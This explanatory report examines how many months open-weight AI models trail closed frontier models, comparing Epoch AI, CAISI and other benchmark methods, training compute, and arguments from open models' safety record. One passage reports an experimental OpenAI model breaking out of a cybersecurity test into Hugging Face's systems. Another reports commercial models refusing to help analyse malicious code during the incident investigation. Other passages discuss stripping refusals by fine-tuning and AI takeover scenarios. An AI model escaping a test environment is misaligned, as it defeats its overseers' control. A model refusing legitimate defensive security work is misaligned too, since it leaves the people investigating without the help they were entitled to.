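# How far open-weight models trail frontier closed models in dangerous capabilities

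## Open-weight models and the safety record they are said to provide

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a developer adjusts during training, and they determine how the model responds to any input. A large language model has billions or trillions of them. A closed model's weights are private, and people can use the model only through its developer's own services, such as a website or a paid programming interface. Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's main GPT models are closed. Frontier models are the most capable models publicly released at a given date, and since 2023 they have been closed.

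Language models with downloadable weights have been in wide public use for more than three years without a catastrophe. Some people take this record as evidence that AI risk is overstated. The strength of this evidence depends on how capable those models were, and in particular on how far they trailed the closed models available at the time.

Companies and journalists often call open-weight models "open source". In *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, a September 2026 *Scientific American* article, Hall calls the phrase imprecise because developers who publish weights usually keep the training data and code private.

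### What publication changes

A set of weights is a computer file. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). A compressed version of Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller model from Alibaba, takes up 16.8 gigabytes, and a reasonably good laptop can run a model of that size.

Once a developer posts a model's weights, usually on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, nobody can recall the copies. Supporters and critics of open release agree on this. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter of July 2026, argues against restricting open weights but concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control". Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied three days later that open weights may carry more risk than closed models, because guardrails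 and monitoring are very hard to apply to them and a developer cannot withdraw them.

The developer of an open-weight model cannot monitor copies running on other people's computers, because those copies send nothing back. With a closed model, the developer can read incoming requests, ban an account, tighten a filter overnight or shut down the whole service. Two members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to be able to cut off a model in a crisis. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, in *AI #179 Part 2*) noted that open-weight models cannot have such a switch and that the bill in effect exempts them.

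Anyone who has the weights can also remove a model's refusals, with slightly more work. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests, and this can be undone by fine-tuning, which means training the model further, on examples that reward compliance. Fine-tuning takes "little expertise or cost", according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* It can also make a model more skilled. Cursor, which makes programming tools, built its Composer 2 model by fine-tuning Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

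Downloading a model is much easier than running it, at least for the largest models. Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models in the newsletter Interconnects, guessed in April 2026 that a model with 8 trillion parameters would need on the order of a hundred Nvidia H100 chips, at about $10,000 a day, though he warned readers not to rely on the exact figure. People who can't run such a model themselves can often rent access from hosting companies. On the day Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, seven providers were already offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter.

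Because safeguards are so easy to remove, some developers have begun to limit models' dangerous capabilities directly. Moonshot said it had removed hacking material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A model trained this way could keep up with closed models at ordinary programming and still trail them at attacking computer systems.

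### The main model families and their release dates

Six model families matter most for the safety record: Meta's Llama, which came first; Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's models, Moonshot's Kimi and Z.ai's GLM, which are all Chinese; and OpenAI's gpt-oss. According to a Mozilla count that Hall cites, seven of the ten models that OpenRouter's customers used most in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight.

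Models in the same family can differ in whether their weights are open. Alibaba kept Qwen 3.7 Max closed in May 2026, then chose to open its successor, Qwen 3.8 Max. Developers also tend to sell access to a model before they publish its weights. Moonshot gave paying customers access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and released the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The dates below are when the weights were released.

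| Weights published | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Llama 2 | Meta |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 | Meta |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek |
| April 2025 | Qwen3 | Alibaba |
| July 2025 | Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss | OpenAI |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI |
| December 2025 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek |
| January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI |
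| February 2026 | GLM-5, Qwen3.5 | Z.ai, Alibaba |
| April 2026 | GLM-5.1, DeepSeek V4 | Z.ai, DeepSeek |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI |
| August 2026 | Qwen 3.8 27B, DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | Alibaba, DeepSeek |
| By October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI |

GLM-5.4 is not on the list because Z.ai had only begun selling access to it on 23 November 2026. The company promised to release the weights after "necessary safety hardening" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *GLM-5.4*).

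### Capability, safeguards and tendencies

A dangerous capability is an ability that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or the model used it without authorisation. The main concerns are biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks, and autonomous action, meaning long chains of steps that a model carries out without a person approving each one.

The usual measure of a model's potential for misuse is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a harmful task with the model than with ordinary resources such as web search. A model can output a lot of alarming microbiology and still give no uplift if the same material is in a library and the hard part is the laboratory work.

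Safeguards are the measures a developer takes against misuse, such as trained refusals, filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring and account bans. They limit what users can get from a model but do not reduce its underlying ability. If a model refuses to help a tester with a nerve agent, the tester learns about its safeguards but very little about its knowledge of chemistry. The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the US military academy, writes that capability "sets the upper limit of the threat" and that, within that limit, how readily the model complies determines what an attacker gets. An attacker can modify an open-weight model to comply more readily, so its capability matters more.

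How a model tends to act unprompted is a separate question from how capable it is. A highly capable model may never take a harmful step that nobody asked for, while a less capable one may try often and fail. Researchers call it misalignment when a model pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend.

In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a cybersecurity test and got into Hugging Face's systems, which took both ability and a tendency to go beyond the test. When Hugging Face sought help investigating the attack, safeguards on commercial American models caused them to refuse to analyse some of the malicious code, so the company used a Chinese open-weight model instead.

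How dangerous a model is also depends on its harness, the software that gives it tools, files and the ability to run code, turning a chatbot into an agent. Hanna Foerster, a Cambridge computer scientist whom Hall interviewed, attributes much of the danger to the harness. The developer's harness is not released with the weights, but other people can build their own.

### The argument from the record

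The misuse version of the argument is that terrorists and criminals have had every chance to use capable models for mass harm, because the models have been free to download for years and anyone can strip out their safeguards. On this view, the warnings were exaggerated because no catastrophe has resulted.

The misalignment form of the argument starts from the same facts. People have run open-weight models in great numbers, often as agents and often with little supervision, and none has escaped human control with disastrous results. The conclusion is that the fear of AI systems pursuing dangerous aims of their own is exaggerated too.

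The misuse form of the argument responds to predictions that people actually made. OpenAI withheld the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse. In October 2023, MIT researchers examined what a malicious user could learn from open models about making pandemic pathogens. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, their main advice to policymakers was "to essentially ban open foundation models". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagreed in May 2024. In Princeton Engineering's *Is AI too dangerous to release openly?* (2024), they judged panic over open release unwarranted and called for regular re-evaluation of the risks.

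Lambert cited the safety record of open-weight models in April 2026, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*. Anthropic had just announced Claude Mythos, a closed model with strong hacking skills, and some commentators were warning about an eventual open-weight equivalent. Lambert replied that people had called open-weight models extremely dangerous at the time of GPT-2 and again at the time of GPT-4, and that both waves "came and went". But he considered cyber attack a far more tangible danger than the earlier ones, and allowed that above some level of capability an open release might become "morally grey".

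The industry letter of July 2026 asks for "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms", a standard under which a clean safety record counts against new restrictions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 companies that had signed by early August, with OpenAI among the later signatories. Anthropic did not sign, and Amodei replied that testing before release should settle whether open models pose an increased risk.

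Fewer named people have made the misalignment form of the argument, and those who come closest rely partly on other grounds. Salvatore Sanfilippo, the Italian programmer who created the Redis database and blogs as antirez, argued in July 2026 that open weights are the mildest of the AI risks. Sanfilippo wrote that developers release open models after testing them and after similarly capable closed models have been in use for some time, so the first serious accident will probably happen inside a frontier laboratory. But Sanfilippo also believes that AI may soon be very dangerous, and is reassured only about open release. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, goes further in dismissing the danger, and bases this on comparisons with older technologies. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported that LeCun, speaking at the VivaTech fair, compared AI with the printing press and with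 email, which brought spam and scams that people then dealt with.

The record includes harm from open-weight image generators, which abusers have used to make sexual images of real people, including children. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, has found that makers of child abuse imagery prefer open models because they run offline, where no moderator can reach them. The safety argument based on the record concerns catastrophes, meaning harm on the scale of mass casualties or the loss of human control.

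### Why the lag matters to the argument

The lag is the time between a closed model reaching some level of capability and an open-weight model reaching the same level. It matters because the safety record of weaker models may not apply to stronger ones.

Suppose that a model must reach a certain level of capability before it can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and that a closed model reaches that level first, with its developer's filters and monitoring in place. Until an open-weight model reaches it too, the safety record of open-weight models will contain no such attack, whether the capability is harmless in practice or as dangerous as people fear.

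The time since that crossing also matters. By early December 2026, Llama 2 had been downloadable for about forty months and Kimi K3.1 Pro for one. An attack that takes a year to prepare could already have happened with Llama 2, but not with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Several defenders of open release already use the lag in their arguments. Lambert calls a delay of 6 to 18 months "a total blessing" because it gives everyone a chance to watch a new ability in closed models before it spreads. Scott Alexander, who says he is neutral on open weights, makes a similar argument about an AI takeover in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). If closed models were safely aligned and open ones were not, he writes, the closed models would have about six months to warn people and prepare.

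Alexander gives a reason to expect some warning of misuse in the record. He argues that AI will make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times more effective, and that the first small AI-assisted attack would prompt governments to act. The best objection, in his view, is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody might attempt an attack in the short interval between those two levels. The record would then contain no AI-assisted attacks until AI reached the more dangerous level.

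The lag can also vary by type of ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page where the research institute collects its measurements, puts it at four months for general capability and six to seven months for cyber skills.

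## How the lag on general benchmarks is measured

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. An index combines many benchmarks, usually in mathematics, science, programming and reasoning, into one number for each model. Epoch AI's four-month figure for general capability comes from such an index. Other estimates from 2026 range from about two to ten months, and much of that spread comes from differences in how people measure the lag.

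### Lag and score gap

The lag, which is a length of time, can change separately from the score gap, which is the difference in points on a given date. On 20 April 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's scale of general capability. The best closed model that day, GPT-5.4 Pro, had 157.7, so the score gap was 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4, and the score gap rose to 7.8 points. The lag grew by only three days, because Kimi K2.6 still matched the same older closed models.

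When nobody releases anything, the score gap stays where it is and the lag grows by a day every day.

Another index, which Artificial Analysis (2026) compiles from nine tests, gives a similar result. The blog post *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used it to estimate how far Z.ai's GLM-5.2 trailed closed models in June 2026. GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level that GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5, which was already out by then, scored 60.

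Most published lags give the age of the closed models that open-weight models now match. Nobody can measure how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed model until one does. A sudden advance in closed models therefore increases the measured lag only gradually, as months pass without an open-weight model catching up.

### Epoch AI's day-by-day count

The ECI scores models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI fits a statistical model to many benchmark scores and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The original GPT-4, from March 2023, scores about 126.

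For its May 2026 estimate, Epoch AI identified the open-weight model with the highest ECI score as of each day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it then found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that open-weight model, and counted the days between the two dates. The lag is the average of these counts.

The word "significantly" matters because every ECI score is an estimate. Epoch AI measures the uncertainty by bootstrapping. It draws a random sample of its benchmark results with replacement, so some results appear several times and others not at all. It recomputes every model's ECI from that sample, then repeats the process with new samples. Epoch AI compares the two models within the same sample, so a sample that raises all the scores need not change their order. An open-weight model that scores higher in at least 5% of the samples counts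 as having plausibly caught up.

By this rule, the average lag was four months. It rises to six months if the open-weight model's point estimate (its single best-guess score) must be higher than the closed model's. The average score gap was 8 points (90% confidence interval: 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch AI had found a lag of three months and a score gap of about 7 points.

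Kimi K2.6 shows how the choice of rule affects the measured lag. It scores 151.6, above GPT-5 (150.0) but below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) and Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3). If only point estimates count, it had caught up with every closed model released before Gemini 3 Pro, so it was five months behind on its release day. The 5% rule can also treat it as having caught up with closed models that score slightly higher, and each of these shortens the lag.

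| Closed models that count as matched | First leader not matched | Kimi K2.6's lag on 20 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to GPT-5 (150.0) | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | 5.0 months |
| Up to Gemini 3 Pro (153.5) | GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 December 2025 | 4.3 months |
| Up to GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2) | GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 2.4 months |
| Up to Claude Opus 4.6 (155.3) and GPT-5.3 Codex (155.9) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 February 2026 | 2.0 months |

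Epoch AI's error ranges for single models do not determine which row the 5% rule selects, because comparing models in pairs cancels much of the error they share. Some analysts instead measure the lag from the matched model's release. By that convention, Kimi K2.6 trails GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, by 8.4 months.

When the lag is based on point estimates, a tiny difference in score can change it by months. GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94, which is 0.06 points below GPT-5 and puts it eight months behind. A score just above 150 would have put it less than five months behind. The 5% rule reduces such jumps, but it is lenient to open-weight models because it treats them as caught up whenever the two models cannot be distinguished from the data, so noisier scores produce a shorter lag.

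The score gap supports an estimate closer to six months. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that pace, an 8-point rise takes nearly seven months.

### CAISI's method and DeepSeek V4 Pro

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, tests models for the US government. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier.

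CAISI's method comes from item response theory (IRT), which examiners developed for comparing students. IRT estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together, from who got what right. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

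pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, its probability of solving the task is one half. This is the one-parameter version of IRT because difficulty is the only number used to describe each task. It assumes that every task separates stronger models from weaker ones equally sharply. CAISI says it chose this version because it is simple and predicts results well.

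CAISI fitted the formula to results from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to five domains (cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and equal weight to each benchmark within a domain. It reports ability on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure.

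DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. Under the formula, this 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a harder task one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 61% of the time.

The benchmark results behind those scores are uneven:

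| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| FrontierScience (science) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 97% | 92% | 100% |
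| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| Overall IRT score | 800 | 999 | 1260 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro scores about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 on the five mathematics and science benchmarks, and slightly higher on four of them. Nearly all of its deficit comes from the cyber challenges, the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and PortBench, which tests whether a model can rewrite a command-line program in another programming language.

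DeepSeek's own technical report put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, while CAISI put it level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty installation is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap came from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including PortBench, whose tasks are secret, and a version of ARC-AGI-2 that only a few outside parties may have seen.

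Epoch AI gave DeepSeek V4 Pro an ECI score of 149.2, just under GPT-5. By point estimates, that is a lag of eight and a half months, which is broadly consistent with CAISI's finding for the model. Epoch AI's average lag is shorter because it uses the best open-weight model on each day, which in late April was Kimi K2.6, and because it counts scores that fall just short as matches.

CAISI's trend lines also compare American models with Chinese ones, rather than closed models with open-weight ones. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That is more than twice the lag it found for open-weight models up to October 2025. One reason is that some of the best early open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1, were American.

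### Objections to CAISI's estimate

Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, pointed out that the lag widens over time on CAISI's chart. Lambert (2026) had already objected to measurements of this kind in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, arguing that a single number hides which abilities the models have. He named ARC-AGI-2 as one of a few unusual tests on which open-weight models are very far behind, and said that they do unexpectedly well on countless others.

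That objection has some merit when applied to CAISI's weighting. ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning benchmark in the table, and CTF-Archive-Diamond is the only cyber one. If each domain's weight is divided among its listed benchmarks, those two tests each get a fifth of the total weight and PortBench gets a tenth. The three tests where DeepSeek V4 Pro does worst would then make up half the total. Someone who cared mainly about mathematics and science could fairly report almost no lag behind Claude Opus 4.6.

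CAISI's best answer is that it committed to the overall suite before seeing the results, so it did not pick tests because DeepSeek V4 Pro failed them. DeepSeek chose its own list and had an obvious interest in the outcome. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI's next evaluation, left out ARC-AGI-2 and still found GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. This shows that a substantial lag does not depend on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, though it can't show what DeepSeek V4 Pro would have scored without them, because it concerns a different model.

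CAISI also ran the agent tasks with one generic harness and a fixed budget of tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. A model that its developer had trained to work with different software might do worse in these tests. CAISI acknowledges that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of differences in prompts, harness and budget. GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics benchmarks fell by 5 to 10% when CAISI tested it without a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics.

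CAISI downloaded the open models' weights and ran them on servers it rented, using the developers' recommended settings. Testers who rely on outside hosting companies may mistake a configuration error for a weakness in the model. CAISI also gave every model the same harness and budget on a given benchmark, which makes the comparison cleaner but may not show each model's best performance.

An IRT score also covers only the skills its tests measure. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed Kimi K3 on a cyber scale using a single benchmark of 41 tasks, and the estimate had a wider error range than those for the other models.

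### Why the same model gets different lags

Differences in method are clearest when several groups measure the same model, and GLM-5.2 is the best-documented case. Z.ai described its coding ability as roughly between that of Claude Opus 4.7, released two months earlier, and Claude Opus 4.8, released less than three weeks earlier. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis ran their own set of agent benchmarks and found that GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 six months after GPT-5.2's release.

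| Yardstick for GLM-5.2 | Closest closed models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's description of its coding ability | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 | Up to 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, as yaroslavvb computes it | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Agent benchmarks of Cloutier and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI's overall score | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI's September ECI data, by point estimates | Above GPT-5 Pro, below Gemini 3 Pro | 7 months |

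For GLM-5.2, as for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the developer's own claim gives the shortest lag. Z.ai had described the model as close to Claude Opus 4.8 in coding, but it scored 42% on CAISI's PortBench, against 61% for Opus 4.8.

Unlike PortBench, most benchmarks are public. Public tasks can end up in a model's training data by accident, and a developer can build practice exercises that closely resemble them. In both cases, the score rises faster than the ability. To see the effect, one can measure the time between the first closed model crossing a score threshold on a benchmark and the first open-weight model crossing it. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them 4.3 months later. When this method was applied to 17 benchmarks in the spring of 2026, the lag was about 4 to 6 months on the public ones and 8 to 10 months on the private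 ones.

The private figure may be somewhat too high. People who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty set-up can lower the score. Some of the benchmarks treated as private have also been partly exposed to closed developers. Still, Epoch AI accepts that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, and lists this as a reason its four-month estimate may be too low.

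Lambert thinks the leading Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks than the closed American ones do, because they want to appear close behind. But he also considers their models strong, and calls it naive to think this is all they are doing. He says the richest American laboratories pay heavily for new training exercises, and the developers following them buy the same material later at a steep discount. That would help open-weight models keep up on established kinds of task but leave them further behind on new ones.

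The lag also seems to depend on the length of the tasks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put the lag at four to eight months, using outside data on models up to autumn 2025. The four-month estimate came from the Artificial Analysis index. The eight-month estimate, which UK AISI treats as an upper bound, came from the non-profit METR, which measures how long a task, timed by how long it would take a person, a model can complete half the time. UK AISI suggests that the estimates may differ because developers behind the frontier tune more heavily to popular benchmarks, or because open-weight models struggle more with long tasks done as an agent. If the second explanation is right, popular indexes understate the lag for autonomous action and multi-step cyber attacks.

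The choice of tasks can reverse the trend. Cloutier and colleagues use different benchmarks for the early scaling, reasoning and agentic periods, because older tests stop distinguishing between models once most of them score near the top. In each period they measure how long open-weight models took to match the first important closed model. It took 8.5 months in the reasoning period and 4.8 in the agentic one, when Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5. They conclude that open-weight models catch up twice as fast in each successive period, while CAISI's trend lines show the gap widening. Both can be true because closed developers now release new models more often, so a follower may match the first model of a new kind sooner and still fall further behind the latest one. The distance to the latest model is more informative about which dangerous capabilities people can already download.

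Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their composite, yet they still preferred Fable for their daily work. They think this is partly because Anthropic's products are better, but largely because benchmarks are an imperfect proxy for real work.

All of these figures exclude unreleased closed models. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, according to Cloutier and colleagues. They estimate a delay of 114 days for Claude Fable 5, assuming the underlying Mythos model finished training in mid-February 2026. An open-weight model four months behind the best public model may therefore be about eight months behind a laboratory's best internal model. That longer lag is a better measure of how much warning a laboratory could give the public.

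### The scores of late 2026

Kimi K3 had the highest open-weight score in the ECI data of 1 September 2026, at 157.3, followed by Qwen 3.8 Max at 156.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 at 155.2. Moonshot had promoted Kimi K3 with results on 35 benchmarks. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01 (2026) in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. But an early, unofficial estimate of its ECI score fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models, as thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3*.

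When Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July, the leading closed model was Claude Fable 5, with a score of 162.5. Kimi K3 trailed it by about 5 points, less than the average gap for the first five months of the year. By point estimates, Kimi K3 had passed GPT-5.3 Codex but not GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out on 5 March, so it was a little over four months behind.

Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174, according to *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, about 17 points above Kimi K3's 157. That gap was more than twice the average Epoch AI had measured in the spring, but the lag in time grew much less. Closed models had passed Kimi K3's level in March, so by November Kimi K3 was about eight months behind.

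Both numbers are probably somewhat too large. The September data contain no score for GLM-5.3, and they predate the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in early November. Epoch AI also recalculates all scores as new results come in, which can shift old ones by several points. For example, the first Kimi K2's score rose from 134.8 in Epoch AI's October 2025 data to 140.6 in its May 2026 data.

Much of the wider score gap comes from how quickly closed models improved. The straight line Epoch AI fitted in September predicted a leading score of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% prediction interval of 164 to 174, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that range. No open-weight model in the September data had a point estimate as high as that of GPT-5.4 Pro, which was by then eight months old.

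## The gap in training compute

Most developers of open-weight models have far less computing power than the leading closed developers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Yet the best open-weight models are only months behind on general benchmarks. Lawmakers use training compute as a stand-in for danger, so it matters why the lag is so short despite the large gap in compute.

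### How to estimate training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. When a developer publishes enough detail, anyone can estimate it with a simple formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses to process any one token, and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per active parameter for each training token. Reading the token takes two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

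*Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) reports that Moonshot's model of July 2025 has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (15.5 × 10¹²), or 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. According to the *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), the model's successor, Kimi K2.5, added about 15 trillion tokens. That brings the total to about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10²⁴.

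Epoch AI attaches a confidence label to each estimate. The figure for Llama 3.1 405B comes from a separate Epoch AI list, which uses different labels.

| Model | Weights | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | High precision | About GPT-4's level |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | Open | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 142.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | Confident | 140.8 |
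| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Open | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148.2 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126.0 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150.0 |
| Grok 4 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147.4 |

These data predate Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 104 billion active parameters but no token count. The formula gives about 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP if Kimi K3 trained on as many tokens as Kimi K2, and 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly as much as GPT-4, if it trained on as many as Kimi K2.5. Kimi K3 would have needed more than 100 trillion tokens to reach the estimate for GPT-5.

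### The compute lag since 2024

In November 2024, TIME reported on an Epoch AI study that compared open and closed models by benchmark scores and training compute. Ben Cottier, who led the study, estimated that the best open models were about a year behind in performance. Llama 3.1 405B took about 16 months to match the first GPT-4. It was also the first open-weight model on Epoch AI's list to exceed GPT-4's training compute, so the lag in compute was also about 16 months.

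Open-weight models have since become much more capable without using more training compute. Kimi K2.5 used about 15% as much as Llama 3.1 405B and just over a quarter as much as GPT-4, which was released 34 months before it. Yet it scores 22 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI and is within two points of GPT-5, which was less than six months old when Kimi K2.5 came out.

Meta had been training a bigger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, with an estimated 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but reportedly discussed abandoning it in favour of a closed model. Epoch AI compared the largest training runs of open-weight and closed models and found that the compute gap has grown since 2024, though not dramatically.

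GPT-5 used about 11 times as much training compute as Kimi K2.5, if the estimate for GPT-5 is right. Grok 4 used 86 times as much and scored slightly lower, but Epoch AI suspects that xAI's recent models are inefficient for their size. GPT-5 is therefore the more useful comparison.

### Better algorithms and sparser models

Training methods keep improving, so a developer who trains a model later needs less compute for the same result. For example, the Kimi Team reports that Muon, the optimizer it uses to adjust a model's parameters during training, substantially outperforms the widely used AdamW with the same compute and model size. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), says that changes to design, training and data made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. At that pace, efficiency would have improved by a factor of only about 1.5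 in the roughly five and a half months between GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5.

That figure may leave out some of the gains from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at practice tasks. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026).

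Followers can also copy a new method once someone else has shown that it works. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several laboratories built their own within months, some with several times less compute. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that DeepSeek-R1 took about a tenth as much compute as o1.

But closed developers can use the same methods, and they read the papers that open developers publish. If an idea doubles everyone's efficiency, a tenfold compute gap is still tenfold. Some ideas favour the larger developer. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) notes that many innovations help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Copying also takes time, because a follower has to work out what the leader did and then spend perhaps three months on a new training run.

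A mixture-of-experts design explains much of the drop in compute since Llama 3.1 405B. Such a model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Kimi K2 has 384 experts and uses eight per token, so only about 3% of its trillion parameters are active at a time. *Read on Kimi-K2* (jianyuh, 2025) describes the experiments behind this choice, in which adding more experts at a fixed amount of compute consistently improved the model's predictions.

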